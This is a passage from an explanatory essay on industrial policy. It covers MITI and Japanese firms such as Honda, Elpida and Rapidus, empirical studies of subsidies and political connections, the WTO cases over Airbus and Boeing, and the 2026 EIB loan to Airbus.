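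Banks and other industries disliked the powers the bill would have given to officials, and parliament let it drop. MITI helped bring about the merger of Nissan and Prince in 1966, but Japan kept many more car makers than the ministry had wanted. Several of them, including Honda, became very successful exporters.

Honda's account is a company history and naturally emphasises its founder's defiance, but the main facts are not in doubt. They suggest that MITI's plan would have excluded one of the industry's best firms. They do not prove that consolidation would have failed, since Toyota and Nissan were already the leaders and might also have done well in an industry with fewer firms.

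### Three readings of MITI's role

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave MITI its reputation with *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of its policies from 1925 to 1975. He described Japan as a developmental state, one that makes economic growth its first aim and gives a small, highly trained bureaucracy the authority to pursue it. In his account, officials chose industries with good prospects and sent them credit and technology, but left private firms to compete. Johnson did not claim that MITI always succeeded, and he covered its defeat over the 1960s bill at length.

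Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995) picks up where Johnson's history ends, covering MITI's high-technology consortia from the mid-1970s onwards. Callon found conflict in consortia that outsiders had seen as harmonious. MITI fought other ministries for control of the new industries, and the firms resisted sharing research with their competitors, even in the VLSI project. Callon argues that the policy's success undermined it. Once the firms had caught up with the Americans, they had their own money and technology and little need for MITI, which no longer had a foreign leader to copy and had to guess where technology was going.

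Yoshiro Miwa and Mark Ramseyer also reject the story for the earlier decades. In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2006) and related articles, they argue that officials lacked the legal power to make firms obey, and that conservative politicians, who answered to voters, kept the bureaucrats in check. In their account, firms followed guidance only when it suited them, and the growth came from markets. The Cato Institute's *Japanese Economic Success* (1984) gives a compatible explanation, crediting the government mainly with low spending, small deficits and falling taxes.

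Johnson and Callon can both be right, because they describe different periods. Miwa and Ramseyer disagree with Johnson about the same years, and most of the evidence fits either side. A firm that did what MITI asked may have obeyed or may have wanted to do so anyway. The useful cases are those in which the firm and the ministry wanted different things. IBM agreed to license its patents and Sumitomo Metal cut its output, but Honda built its cars. MITI controlled a permit that IBM needed and coal imports that Sumitomo needed. It had no such power over Honda, because parliament had not passed the bill that would have granted it.

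This pattern suggests that MITI had real power but depended on a few specific controls, which explains why its influence fell when Japan gave them up. Three famous disputes are too few to settle the matter, and the ministry could win a dispute even when its policy was bad. Statistical tests can provide broader evidence by comparing many industries.

### Elpida, Japan Display and Rapidus

Japan made roughly half of the world's chips in the late 1980s and makes about 10 per cent today, according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). As its makers lost ground, mostly to South Korean and Taiwanese firms, the ministry shifted from supporting competing Japanese firms to supporting mergers of weakened ones.

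Elpida, founded in 1999, combined the DRAM memory-chip businesses of NEC and Hitachi, and later took over Mitsubishi's. *第二次半導体国家プロジェクトの発足*, a Yamaguchi University paper, quotes a March 2002 newspaper in which NEC's president recalled that by 2001 memory chip prices had fallen to a twentieth in little more than a year. During the next slump, in 2009, the state-owned Development Bank of Japan invested 30 billion yen in Elpida. The company still went bankrupt in February 2012. The state had let its champion fail, which France never did with Bull. The American firm Micron bought Elpida the following year and kept its Hiroshima factory running, but Japan had lost its last large DRAM maker. A Tokyo court also convicted a former senior METI official of buying Elpida shares using inside knowledge of the government's rescue plans.

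Japan Display, formed in 2012 from the small-screen businesses of Sony, Toshiba and Hitachi, lasted longer but did no better. A state-backed fund invested 200 billion yen for 70 per cent of the shares. The company came to depend on Apple for much of its revenue and was late to develop the OLED screens that Apple later chose for its phones. It lost money year after year, and the fund lent it more money before selling its remaining shares at a loss in 2025. Each merger combined businesses that their parent companies wanted to be rid of, so the poor results partly reflect how weak those businesses already were.

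Rapidus, founded in 2022, is a larger bet on a new company. It aims to use IBM technology to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced now in production. The table combines figures from Arab News Japan's *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026), Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* and Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

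| Support from the Japanese state | Billion yen | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development aid | 2,354 | Approved by April 2026 |
| Further research and development aid | about 300 | Under consideration |
| Shares | 250 | Bought by June 2026 |
| Further shares | 400 | Planned over three years, to fiscal 2029 |
| Total | about 3,300 | |

Japan's three largest banks also plan to lend Rapidus about 2,000 billion yen, and in August the ministry intended to guarantee around 80 per cent of the loans. If Rapidus borrowed the full amount and then failed, the guarantees could cost the state up to 1,600 billion yen more. Rapidus expects to need 7,000 billion yen in total investment, up from an earlier estimate of about 5,000 billion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025).

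Private companies have risked much less on Rapidus. In February 2026, 32 of them, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, invested 167.6 billion yen, after a first investment of 7.3 billion. That is about 6 per cent of all the aid and share capital approved or paid by June, whereas the VLSI firms paid 60 per cent of that project's cost. The investors include possible customers, but stakes this small are little evidence of whether they expect Rapidus to succeed.

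The state has kept more control over Rapidus than France had over Bull's spending in the early 1990s. Its "golden share" lets it veto important decisions. It started with about 10 per cent of the votes but can raise its share if the company gets into trouble, up to a limit that was 40 per cent at first and rose to 60 per cent after the investment made in June, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. These powers let officials replace a failing strategy, but they may not be willing to stop paying, since the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called Rapidus "a national undertaking that must succeed for the benefit of Japan".

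Rapidus has already run into delays. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had made working transistors but was finding it much harder to combine them into memory cells, which almost every processor needs. On 3 December Rapidus postponed some of its chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. It blamed customers' rising demands as AI advances, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*, but still plans to make simpler chips by March 2028. ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the postponed chips are probably the ones with the largest orders. Rapidus's Taiwanese competitor TSMC has been steadily producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple since the summer of 2026.

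## Statistical studies of subsidies and political connections

Economists have studied what state support usually achieves by comparing many industries, firms or countries to see where the support went and what changed as a result.

### Where Japan's support went

Noland and Pack (2005) write in *The East Asian Industrial Policy Experience* that many people regard Japan as a leading example of a country that grew rich by favouring chosen sectors. If this view is right, the industries that received the most help should have been among the most promising. Richard Beason and David Weinstein tested this on 13 industries, from electrical machinery to textiles and mining, in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955–1990)* (1993, published in a journal in 1996).

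They measured four kinds of support: low-interest loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank, subsidies, tax relief and protection from imports. For each kind, they recorded how far an industry's treatment differed from the average, because a tax break that every industry receives gives workers and investors no reason to move between industries.

A disproportionate share of the support went to slow-growing industries. Much of it also went to industries with decreasing returns to scale, where unit costs rise with output. This is the opposite of what the case for strategic trade policy supports, since that case depends on unit costs falling with scale. Mining grew slowly but ranked near the top for loans and subsidies, while electrical machinery, the fastest-growing of the 13 industries, received comparatively little.

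Beason and Weinstein then looked at productivity growth, which is the part of output growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. Suppose an industry's output grows by 8 per cent, its labour by 2 per cent and its capital by 6 per cent, and wages take 60 per cent of its income. Labour and capital account for 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 points of the growth, and productivity for the other 4.4. Beason and Weinstein compared each industry's productivity growth with the support it had received one and five years earlier, and found no evidence that support had raised productivity growth.

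Pinkovskiy, then a student at Columbia University, repeated the analysis for the 1990s in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (2008). He describes the original result slightly more strongly, saying that labour and capital did move into the favoured industries but that those industries tended to have slower productivity growth. In his own data, which covered 20 industries and left out import protection, he found no reliable link in either direction.

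His work also shows how much one industry can affect the results in such a small sample. With all 20 industries included, tax relief had no statistically significant effect. When he removed mining, which combined very large tax breaks with falling output, tax relief appeared to raise productivity. Pinkovskiy doubted this result because the tax data grouped all machinery makers together, so successful electrical firms may have seemed to receive relief that went to struggling makers of other machines. When he also removed the machinery industries, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

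Weinstein returned to the question with Robert Lawrence in *Trade and Growth* (Lawrence and Weinstein 1999). They allowed for two other causes of fast productivity growth: industries far behind their American counterparts can copy them, and industries learn from experience as they produce more. They found that selective cuts in corporate tax raised productivity but that subsidies and other industrial policies did not. Lower tariffs and larger imports also raised it, especially imports that competed directly with Japanese products. They concluded that Japan would have grown faster between 1964 and 1973 with less protection.

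### Why aid to weak industries can look useless

A doctor's sickest patients receive the most treatment and often have the worst results, but this does not mean the treatment harms them. The same problem affects any comparison between subsidies and growth. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, a survey of the research, set it out in a small model where an industry's growth is

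g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

Here A is the growth the industry would achieve if markets worked perfectly, and θ is the share of that growth lost to a market failure, such as knowledge leaking to rivals. The subsidy s removes part of that loss. The last term is the cost of the subsidy, which rises ever faster as the subsidy grows and is higher where officials are less capable.

In an invented example, A is 10 per cent a year and the subsidy costs 5s², so the best subsidy rate equals θ. The table compares a government that gives every industry its best rate with one that favours its political allies. Under the second government, θ is 0.2 in every industry, so any subsidy above 20 per cent is too high.

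| Subsidy rate | Able government: growth without aid | Able government: growth with aid | Favouritism: growth without aid | Favouritism: growth with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

Economists can observe only growth with aid. Under both governments, industries with larger subsidies grow more slowly. The decline is steeper under the able government, even though its largest subsidy adds 1.8 points of growth, while the same subsidy takes away 0.6 points under favouritism. The correlation between subsidies and growth therefore cannot show which kind of government Japan had.

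Comparing growth with earlier support, as Beason and Weinstein did, helps only a little, because an industry in long decline was probably already declining when it received the aid five years before. Juhász and her colleagues point out that Japan openly devoted large sums to such "sunset" industries while also supporting new ones, and they think this partly explains the negative results.

If that aid was meant to spread job losses over more years, productivity growth is a poor measure of its success. Whether the aid was sensible is a separate question, and Maincent and Navarro see no economic case for keeping failing firms alive. They would rather retrain the workers.

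The objection does not affect the finding about where the support went, because establishing that does not require estimating what would have happened without the support. On these four measures, Japan did not concentrate its help on its fastest-growing industries, which counts against the popular picture of officials steadily moving money from old industries to new ones.

This evidence is weaker against the claim that MITI helped particular industries such as computers. Computers were one part of electrical machinery, so even an effective computer programme would hardly show in figures for 13 broad industries. The data also omit administrative guidance and the licensing of foreign technology, which may have mattered more than the state's loans.

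### Research consortia and rivalry at home

Data on individual firms avoid some of these problems. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara asked whether membership in research consortia sponsored by the Japanese government had made firms more inventive. They had usable data on about 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992, a period that starts too late to include the VLSI chip project.

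The two economists measured inventiveness by patents. Japanese patent officials matched each consortium's aims to the relevant patent classes, and the economists counted the patents members took out in those classes before, during and after the project. They did the same for similar firms outside the consortium. This comparison matters because ministries may start consortia in fields where research is already growing quickly, so members' patents might have increased anyway.

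Patenting rose in both groups but more among members. The difference was large in the simpler comparisons, but it shrank to about 5 per cent, measured by American patents, when Branstetter and Sakakibara controlled for the lasting characteristics of each firm in each project. They used American patents as a rough test of quality because Japanese firms applied abroad only for their more promising ideas. This drop suggests that much of the apparent benefit arose because strong firms were more likely to be members.

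Members' lead over other firms in patenting shrank between the fourth and eighth years and then widened again, around the time many projects ended. Under government rules, many patents from joint research belonged to the consortium, so a firm had good reason to keep a useful discovery quiet until the project was over. Firms may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

Even the 5 per cent is uncertain, because some members ran private research alongside the joint project and no one recorded what they spent on it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from extra money instead of better research. *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), an earlier study by the same economists, found that firms which joined consortia often also spent more on research. This is partly reassuring, since it suggests that firms did not use public projects to cut their own budgets.

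A consortium's design seemed to matter more than its budget. Branstetter and Sakakibara scored how similar two firms' research was by comparing their patents across fields. For example, if one firm has 30 patents in chips and 40 in displays, and another has 40 and 30, the score is (30 × 40 + 40 × 30) / (50 × 50) = 0.96, where 50 is the square root of 30² + 40². Firms with no fields in common score 0. Consortia whose members had similar research did better, presumably because those firms could use one another's findings. Consortia also seemed to do worse when their members sold competing products, though the evidence for this was weaker.

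Basic research also worked better than applied research. In a survey of research managers, consortia rated one point higher on a five-point scale of how basic their work was had a 70 to 80 per cent greater increase in patenting. An effect this large calls for caution, because the managers answered at or near the end of the projects, when the results may have influenced their ratings. Still, the finding fits the VLSI project's focus on shared basic problems. Patents and new knowledge do not guarantee a product that anyone will buy, as the Fifth Generation project showed.

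Sakakibara also studied domestic competition with the Harvard economist Michael Porter in *Competing at Home to Win Abroad* (2001). They measured rivalry by how much firms' shares of the Japanese market changed from year to year, rather than by the number of firms, because several firms can divide up a market without competing. Industries with less stable market shares tended to have a larger share of world exports, particularly where firms spent heavily on research. Protection from imports was associated with weaker exports.

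Unstable market shares are an imperfect sign of rivalry, because new technology can shift domestic market shares and raise exports at the same time, even if competition causes neither. The result still supports Marie Anchordoguy's view that competition kept Japan's protected computer makers from falling behind. It also suggests that a government that merges its producers into one champion may remove the pressure that makes an exporter successful.

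### Regional subsidies in Britain

A fairer test of subsidies needs firms that received aid for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A British programme called Regional Selective Assistance, which subsidised investment by manufacturers in poorer areas, provided such a test. EU state aid rules determined which areas qualified and how much of an investment the state could pay for, and these rules changed every seven years.

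*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) uses changes in the EU's rules on which areas qualify for subsidies, and two decades of data on British firms, to estimate what the subsidies did. In a simplified example, an area qualifies when unemployment reaches 10 per cent, and the EU then lowers the threshold to 8. A town with 9 per cent unemployment becomes eligible although nothing about it has changed. If its factories then take on more workers than those in towns whose status stayed the same, the subsidy is a likely cause. The study excludes changes in eligibility that came from an area's own economic growth or decline.

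The study found that raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 per cent and reduced unemployment. *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, an earlier version of the study, found that the new jobs did not displace jobs in nearby areas and that each cost about $6,300, which is cheap for such a programme.

The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies accepted the money without expanding. The earlier version gives firms with more than 150 employees as an example of those that did not respond. This is probably because a large company can usually pay for a worthwhile factory itself, so it takes the subsidy for one it would have built anyway. Officials cannot easily detect this because they see a new factory either way.

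A company with 150 employees is much smaller than a national champion, so the finding applies to champions only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for projects that are too big or too slow for private lenders, as Airbus's first aircraft probably were, and stronger for firms that could raise the money elsewhere.

The subsidies also had no effect on productivity. They succeeded as a jobs policy, but they did not make British factories more efficient.

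Criscuolo and her colleagues also provide direct evidence for the objection to Beason and Weinstein. Their simple comparison of firms with and without aid underestimated the benefit, because the aid had gone to struggling plants in struggling areas. They could correct for this only because the EU had imposed a change in the rules, and Beason and Weinstein had no such change to use.

Juhász and her colleagues describe similar research on two Italian programmes. One, for poor areas, increased employment by 17 per cent over six years. The other ran for decades in southern Italy, and its effects kept growing after it ended, though mainly in places that had good prospects from the start.

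In the 1980s, Japan's Technopolis programme let firms write off high-tech investment faster if they made it away from the largest cities. Investment and employment rose in the chosen areas, but companies with several plants added over six times as many jobs at their plants elsewhere as in those areas. A large company can use local aid to expand in other places, which may suit a government that wants a national champion but not one that wants jobs in a particular town.

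### Political connections and corruption

Governments sometimes want favours as well as jobs from large companies. In *The Cost of Political Connections* (2018), Marianne Bertrand and three colleagues looked for such favours in France, where many heads of large companies had previously been senior civil servants or worked for ministers. They compared where these executives' companies created and cut jobs with where companies run by executives without that background did so.

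Companies with politically connected chief executives created more jobs in areas where elections were close, especially around election time. If these executives had just preferred to employ more people, they would have done so in safe areas too. The most natural explanation is that they were helping politicians they knew win re-election.

Bertrand and her colleagues found little evidence that the companies received more subsidies or tax relief in return. This reverses the usual idea of capture, since the politicians benefited, probably at shareholders' expense. But the companies may have received favours that don't appear in any database, such as a lenient inspection or an informal promise of help in a crisis.

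The measure of connections is also limited, because a shared career or school shows that two people probably know each other but not that either asked for anything. In addition, a company that already depends on the state has more reason to hire a former official as chief executive. The pattern across towns and election years is harder to explain in that way, which makes it the most convincing part of the study.

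Alberto Ades and Rafael Di Tella's *National Champions and Corruption* (1997) compared countries and found more corruption in those that favoured domestic firms more. Both measures came from surveys. Those used to measure favouritism asked business people, for instance, whether foreign companies could compete for public contracts.

Ades and Di Tella then estimated how much corruption reduced the benefits of industrial policy. Support may encourage investment directly, but part of that gain is lost if support also increases corruption and corruption discourages investment. They calculated that between 56 and 84 per cent of the direct effect on investment remained after accounting for corruption.

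This evidence is weaker than the French evidence. A business person who dislikes the government may rate it badly on both favouritism and bribery, which would link the two answers even if the practices were unrelated. Causation may also run the other way, since dishonest politicians have good reason to like a policy that gives them contracts and subsidies to hand out. The countries in the sample also differed in many other ways, such as the quality of their courts and newspapers.

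### Newer methods

Early researchers often measured industrial policy by tariffs because customs tables were easy to find. Juhász and colleagues trained a computer program to read descriptions of thousands of trade and subsidy measures and pick out those that aimed to change the structure of industry. It found 34 such measures worldwide in 2010 and 1,568 in 2022. Tariffs made up less than 1.2 per cent of the total over the period, so a study based on tariffs alone would miss nearly all of these measures. The method counts a grant to one firm and the reorganisation of an entire industry as one measure each, so it shows how often governments act but not how much they spend.

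Other researchers look for historical accidents. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British cotton yarn out of some parts of France more effectively than others. French spinners in the better-protected regions invested more in machinery, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. No official had chosen these regions because they looked promising, so the comparison is good evidence that temporary protection can create a lasting industry.

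A related study found that many of the first French cotton mills had laid out their machinery badly. Later mills learned from these mistakes and earned the profits. An economist who judged support by the early mills' performance would have called it a failure, although the industry as a whole had gained. A national champion could similarly fail but still benefit its industry if other companies hire the engineers it trained.

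The best evidence for a deliberate modern policy comes from South Korea's drive into heavy industry and chemicals in the 1970s. The government began it because it feared for the country's security, and the World Bank declined to fund it. Nathan Lane found that the chosen industries increased their output and exports relative to other industries, and that the industries that bought from them also benefited. But another researcher compared steel policies across countries and found that these policies hurt the exports of steel users in developing countries. We can therefore infer little from Korea's success about how an average government would do.

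Accidents of this kind show what happens when aid reaches firms more or less at random, but governments choose which firms to help. An opponent of subsidies can therefore reply to a good result that in practice lobbyists will decide who gets the money, and a supporter can reply to a bad one that no sensible ministry would hand out aid at random. Juhász and her colleagues accept both replies, and think it is easier to establish with careful statistics whether a market failure exists than whether officials can correct it.

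In *When does industrial policy fail and when can it succeed?*, Garcia Calvo and Hancké (2025) compare successes and failures in European nuclear power, electronics and car making since the 1960s. They argue that a policy needs both firms able to turn public help into better products and national institutions that supply suitable research, skills and finance. A government can create one of these if the other already exists, but will almost certainly fail if it has to create both.

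This rule gives a ministry something to check before it spends money. It is hard to test fairly, though, because a firm's capability is much easier to judge once the firm has succeeded. The method also classes each case as a success or a failure, so it cannot measure how much a policy gained or lost. A firmer test would have people rate firms and institutions without knowing how the policies turned out.

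### Where the studies agree and clash

The research fairly consistently supports competition. In Japan, competition from imports was associated with faster productivity growth, and domestic rivalry was associated with exports. A study of China covered in the survey by Juhász and her colleagues found that subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries. Direct competitors made somewhat worse partners in research consortia, but this need not contradict the other findings, because firms can cooperate on basic research and still compete for customers.

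The evidence on import protection conflicts. Lawrence and Weinstein found that it held Japan back, but the French cotton industry grew while a blockade protected it. The stage of development may explain the difference. French spinners were just beginning to use machines that British mills already had, whereas many Japanese industries in the 1960s were catching up with the leaders. Lawrence and Weinstein argue that foreign competition becomes more valuable as an industry closes the gap. If so, protection should end early, but a government with a soft budget constraint finds it hard to end protection early.

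The studies also differ on the role of politics. Pinkovskiy thinks Japan's pattern of support fits a government rewarding influential industries, but the model by Juhász and her colleagues shows that a well-meaning government could have produced the same pattern. The French study separates the two explanations better, because a sincere effort to correct market failures would be unlikely to follow the election calendar. However, it found evidence only of what companies did for politicians, not of favours in return, which is hard to reconcile with the link to corruption that Ades and Di Tella found across countries. The results may differ because the studies measured different things, since business people's impressions can include favours that French records of subsidies and taxes leave out.

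These studies all estimate average effects across many firms or industries, not what happens when a government chooses a single firm to lead an industry. Averages can mislead when most of the benefit comes from a rare success. Juhász and her colleagues mention Fundación Chile, a public body that backed many new ventures and whose successes, above all in salmon farming, reportedly covered the losses from all its failures. They argue that a government does not need to pick winners reliably as long as it can stop supporting losers. But a government that has put its money into a single champion has no other project to make up the loss if that firm fails.

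## Trade and competition rulings on state-backed firms

Trade judges examine support for one company at a time, and they can read loan contracts that economists rarely see. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has heard two long cases, one on European support for Airbus and the other on American support for Boeing. In each case a panel of experts ruled first, and the WTO's Appellate Body then heard appeals on points of law. In Europe, the European Commission decides whether governments may support a company and whether large companies may merge.

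### How the WTO tests for a subsidy

The WTO does not forbid most subsidies. A government that challenges one must show that public support benefited certain firms or industries and harmed its own industry. The benefit of a state loan is the difference between what the firm pays and what a commercial lender would have charged for a comparable loan. Governments usually prove harm with evidence of a rival's lost sales. Only subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic parts break the rules without proof of harm.

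In a hypothetical example, a government lends an aircraft maker €1,000 million for ten years at 4 per cent, when a bank would have charged 7 per cent. The firm saves €30 million a year in interest. The benefit is the present value of those savings, which is €211 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent, or about a fifth of the loan.

The harm depends on what the firm would have done at the bank's rate. Suppose the new aircraft would have lost €100 million at that rate. With the cheap loan it earns €111 million, so the firm builds it and wins an order worth €2,000 million from a rival. Judges can count the whole order as harm, which is more than nine times the loan's €211 million benefit. But if the aircraft would have earned €50 million at the bank's rate, the firm would have built it anyway, and the rival would probably have lost the order even without the subsidy.

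Launch aid is harder to test because banks do not offer loans that a firm repays only as its aircraft sell. In *Time for Europe to scrap launch aid?* (European Sources Online, 2005), Lancaster University economist Kim Kaivanto proposed calling it a subsidy if the government pays out more than the discounted value of the repayments it can expect. He also warned against using the risk premium of ordinary loans or shares, since launch aid divides the risk differently from both.

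The size of the subsidy depends heavily on the discount rate. The earlier hypothetical loan was for $1,000 million, repaid at $4 million per aircraft. If officials see a 25 per cent chance of selling 100 aircraft, a 25 per cent chance of selling 250 and a 50 per cent chance of selling 420, the expected repayments are worth $720 million at a 5 per cent discount rate, so the subsidy is $280 million. At 10 per cent, the repayments are worth $454 million and the subsidy almost doubles to $546 million. The loan remains a subsidy even if the aircraft sells 420, because WTO judges look at the terms on the day of signing. Europe's reply that Airbus was repaying its loans therefore carried little legal weight.

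### The case against Airbus

Between 1998 and 2000, the United States prepared a complaint about the A380's funding, but Boeing chose not to go ahead for its own business reasons, according to the chronology in European Sources Online. The United States filed its case at the WTO, DS316, in October 2004. The EU immediately filed a complaint about Boeing, and in June 2005 it filed a second one, DS353, which led to the main rulings on Boeing's subsidies.

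In June 2010 the panel in the Airbus case found that European governments had subsidised every Airbus model from the A300 to the A380 through launch aid. The panel estimated a commercial rate by taking the governments' borrowing costs and adding one premium for the company's risk and another for the risk of the particular aircraft. The two sides' experts disagreed widely about the second premium, but even the EU's calculations put the market rate above what the governments had charged.

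The panel also classed some of the German, Spanish and British aid for the A380 as forbidden export subsidies. In May 2011 the Appellate Body overturned that finding but upheld the main finding, that launch aid had caused Boeing to lose sales. It reasoned that Airbus could not have launched the same aircraft at the same time without the aid.

The EU announced in December 2011 that it had complied. By then France, Germany, Spain and Britain had also granted launch aid for the A350, a long-range aircraft that competes with Boeing's 787 and 777. In May 2018 the Appellate Body ruled that the loans for the A380 and A350 had below-market rates and were still causing Boeing to lose orders. The United States lost its claims about the A320 and the A330, which were then Airbus's best-selling models.

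In October 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, the WTO's largest award to that point. They based the figure mainly on the value of orders Boeing lost to the A350 and A380 in the years after the EU's deadline. Reuters journalist Philip Blenkinsop recalls that the tariffs covered aircraft and products such as cheese, so part of the penalty fell on producers who had never received launch aid. The WTO cannot make a company repay a past subsidy. It can only let the injured country restrict trade until the other side changes its policy. In July 2020 Airbus agreed to pay France and Spain higher interest on their A350 loans.

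### The case against Boeing

In March 2011 the panel in the EU's case found that Boeing had received at least $5.3 billion in subsidies between 1989 and 2006. Much of it was research funding from NASA and the Defense Department. A year later the Appellate Body agreed that this research had helped Boeing develop the 787 and had caused Airbus to lose sales. These rulings support Richard Harris's objection that the early simulations treated Boeing as an unsubsidised firm.

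In March 2019 the Appellate Body found that only one American measure was still harming Airbus, a tax cut for aircraft makers in Washington State. The American government valued the cut at roughly $100 million a year. Because the state charged this tax on sales, the cut made each aircraft cheaper to sell and helped Boeing lower its price in close contests for orders. Launch aid had harmed Boeing by bringing new Airbus models to market early.

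Washington State repealed the tax cut in spring 2020. That October, arbitrators nonetheless allowed the EU to impose tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year. American officials said the repeal had removed any basis for tariffs. EU Reporter's *Boeing WTO case* explains that the EU imposed them in November because the United States had not offered a settlement that would lift its own tariffs.

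Arbitrators based the two awards on the harm that remained in certain years, so the awards do not show that Europe subsidised its champion almost twice as heavily as the United States did. A tax cut of $100 million could lead to an award of $4 billion because a small price difference can decide a large order. The WTO also did not assess whether either policy had been worth its cost. Its judges counted the orders that Boeing lost but not the savings of airlines that bought aircraft more cheaply, because the legal test excludes such gains. Brown and Tiemann's *EU State Aid Policy and the EC* cites a WTO estimate that Airbus's entry cut aircraft prices by 3.5 per cent.

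A strategic trade policy that works is likely to lose at the WTO, because it takes profits from a foreign rival, and the rival's lost sales are the evidence against it. Concorde would have been difficult to challenge because it took hardly any sales away from other manufacturers. The Airbus rulings are most useful as evidence of what Airbus would have done without state support. Judges who had seen confidential contracts and business plans concluded that Airbus could not have launched the A380 and A350 as it did without the loans. The A380 then lost a great deal of money, so one of the two projects that public support made possible was a commercial mistake.

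### The truce and the 2026 loan

In June 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years. According to a summary by EUbusiness, they also promised to finance aircraft makers only on market terms, to fund research through an open process, and to avoid research funding or special tax breaks that would harm the other side. The US Trade Representative's announcement also included a joint effort against China's "non-market practices".

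Kaivanto had anticipated such a bargain in 2005. He thought Airbus might benefit if Europe gave up launch aid, because a general ban would also deny launch aid to new rivals in Japan and China and so prolong its duopoly with Boeing. Japan was reportedly already providing $1.6 billion of launch aid for its firms' 35 per cent share of work on the Boeing 787. A ban on subsidies can therefore protect champions that no longer need aid by denying it to new competitors.

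The EU extended its pause on tariffs in the Airbus-Boeing dispute from 11 July 2026, reasoning that the United States had not reimposed its own, and kept the right to review the decision (MLex, *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute*, 2026). The United States had not formally announced an extension when The Business Times published *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus* later that month, but people familiar with the talks said both sides had effectively ended the dispute.

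On 29 June the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending arm, committed €3 billion to Airbus for research and development up to 2030, its largest loan to a company. It signed the first €1 billion immediately. In July Boeing asked the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to obtain a full account of the terms. Boeing pointed out that the announcement had come four days after the EU decided to extend the truce, and that Airbus plans to start developing a successor to the A320neo in 2030.

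On 26 October Greer complained that he still had no details of the loan and warned that it might violate the 2021 agreement. He accused France, Germany and Spain of supporting their "national champion" for decades to gain an unfair advantage (dpa-AFX, 2026). The bank replied that it had lent on market terms under its usual procedures and that Greer's office had not contacted it directly (cash, *Verstoss gegen Einigung?*). Airbus told Deutsche Welle that the loan was standard corporate financing, similar to loans it had taken from the market before. An EU spokesperson said that the loan supported research across civil aviation, defence and security and was "not launch aid for a specific new aircraft program" (Naharnet, *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk*, 2026).

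The 2010 panel considered earlier EIB loans to Airbus subsidies but rejected the American claim against them because it did not find them specific to Airbus or its industry. The bank's statement that it finances thousands of companies a year relies on the same defence. The defence is weaker now because the 2021 promise of market terms covers any financing of aircraft makers, whether or not other industries can get it. The bank's publicity is also hard to reconcile with that defence. The European Investment Bank's *EIB commits €3 billion to Airbus to boost Europe’s industrial base* (2026) described an "unprecedented" sum tailored to innovation at the "European aerospace champion", and its president presented the loan as a sign of strategic autonomy in Euronews' *Airbus loan shows Europe reclaiming strategic autonomy, EIB chief says* (2026).

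Most of the argument depends on the loan's interest rate, which neither the bank nor Airbus has published. iG's *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa* (2026) reports that Inu Manak, a trade specialist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, sees no problem if the rate is not below the market rate. Even if it is below, harm would be difficult to prove. Saving half a percentage point on the full €3 billion would be worth €15 million a year to Airbus, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing an airliner. Boeing could hardly argue that Airbus needed the saving to launch a new aircraft, or that Boeing lost orders because of it. But if Airbus can borrow at the same rate from private lenders, it is not obvious what public purpose the loan serves.

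A court may never rule on this. Fredrik Erixon, who directs a trade policy institute in Brussels, thinks only a full WTO investigation could establish the facts, but Manak sees no American interest in using the WTO. The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Manak expects any next step to be an American investigation under Section 301, which lets the president's trade office impose tariffs on its own. In November an EIB vice-president, Marek Mora, said he knew of no complaint or other formal step and attributed the criticism to the mood before the American elections, according to TASR's *Mora*.

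Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* that the aircraft dispute could threaten the wider trade agreement of 2025, under which most European exports face a 15 per cent American tariff. If that agreement collapsed, the rate could rise to 30 per cent. Champions can thus draw governments into disputes whose costs fall mostly on other industries.

### State aid rules inside the EU

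European governments also have to satisfy the Commission before they support a firm. Article 107 of the EU's main treaty prohibits aid that favours certain companies and threatens to distort competition and trade, but allows exceptions. To decide whether an exception applies, the Commission weighs the aid's benefits against its harm. In Brown and Tiemann's account, the main conditions are that the aid serves a common European objective, such as research that the market would not fund, that it changes what the company does, and that it is no larger than necessary. The Commission can check the last condition against the company's business plans and its profit forecasts with and without the aid.

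This test is broader than the WTO's because it considers consumers and suppliers as well as rivals. It is also stricter, because governments must ask permission before they pay and the Commission can order a company to return unlawful aid with interest. But the Commission relies on forecasts mostly from the government and firm seeking approval, and it has often approved aid to champions, including Bull.

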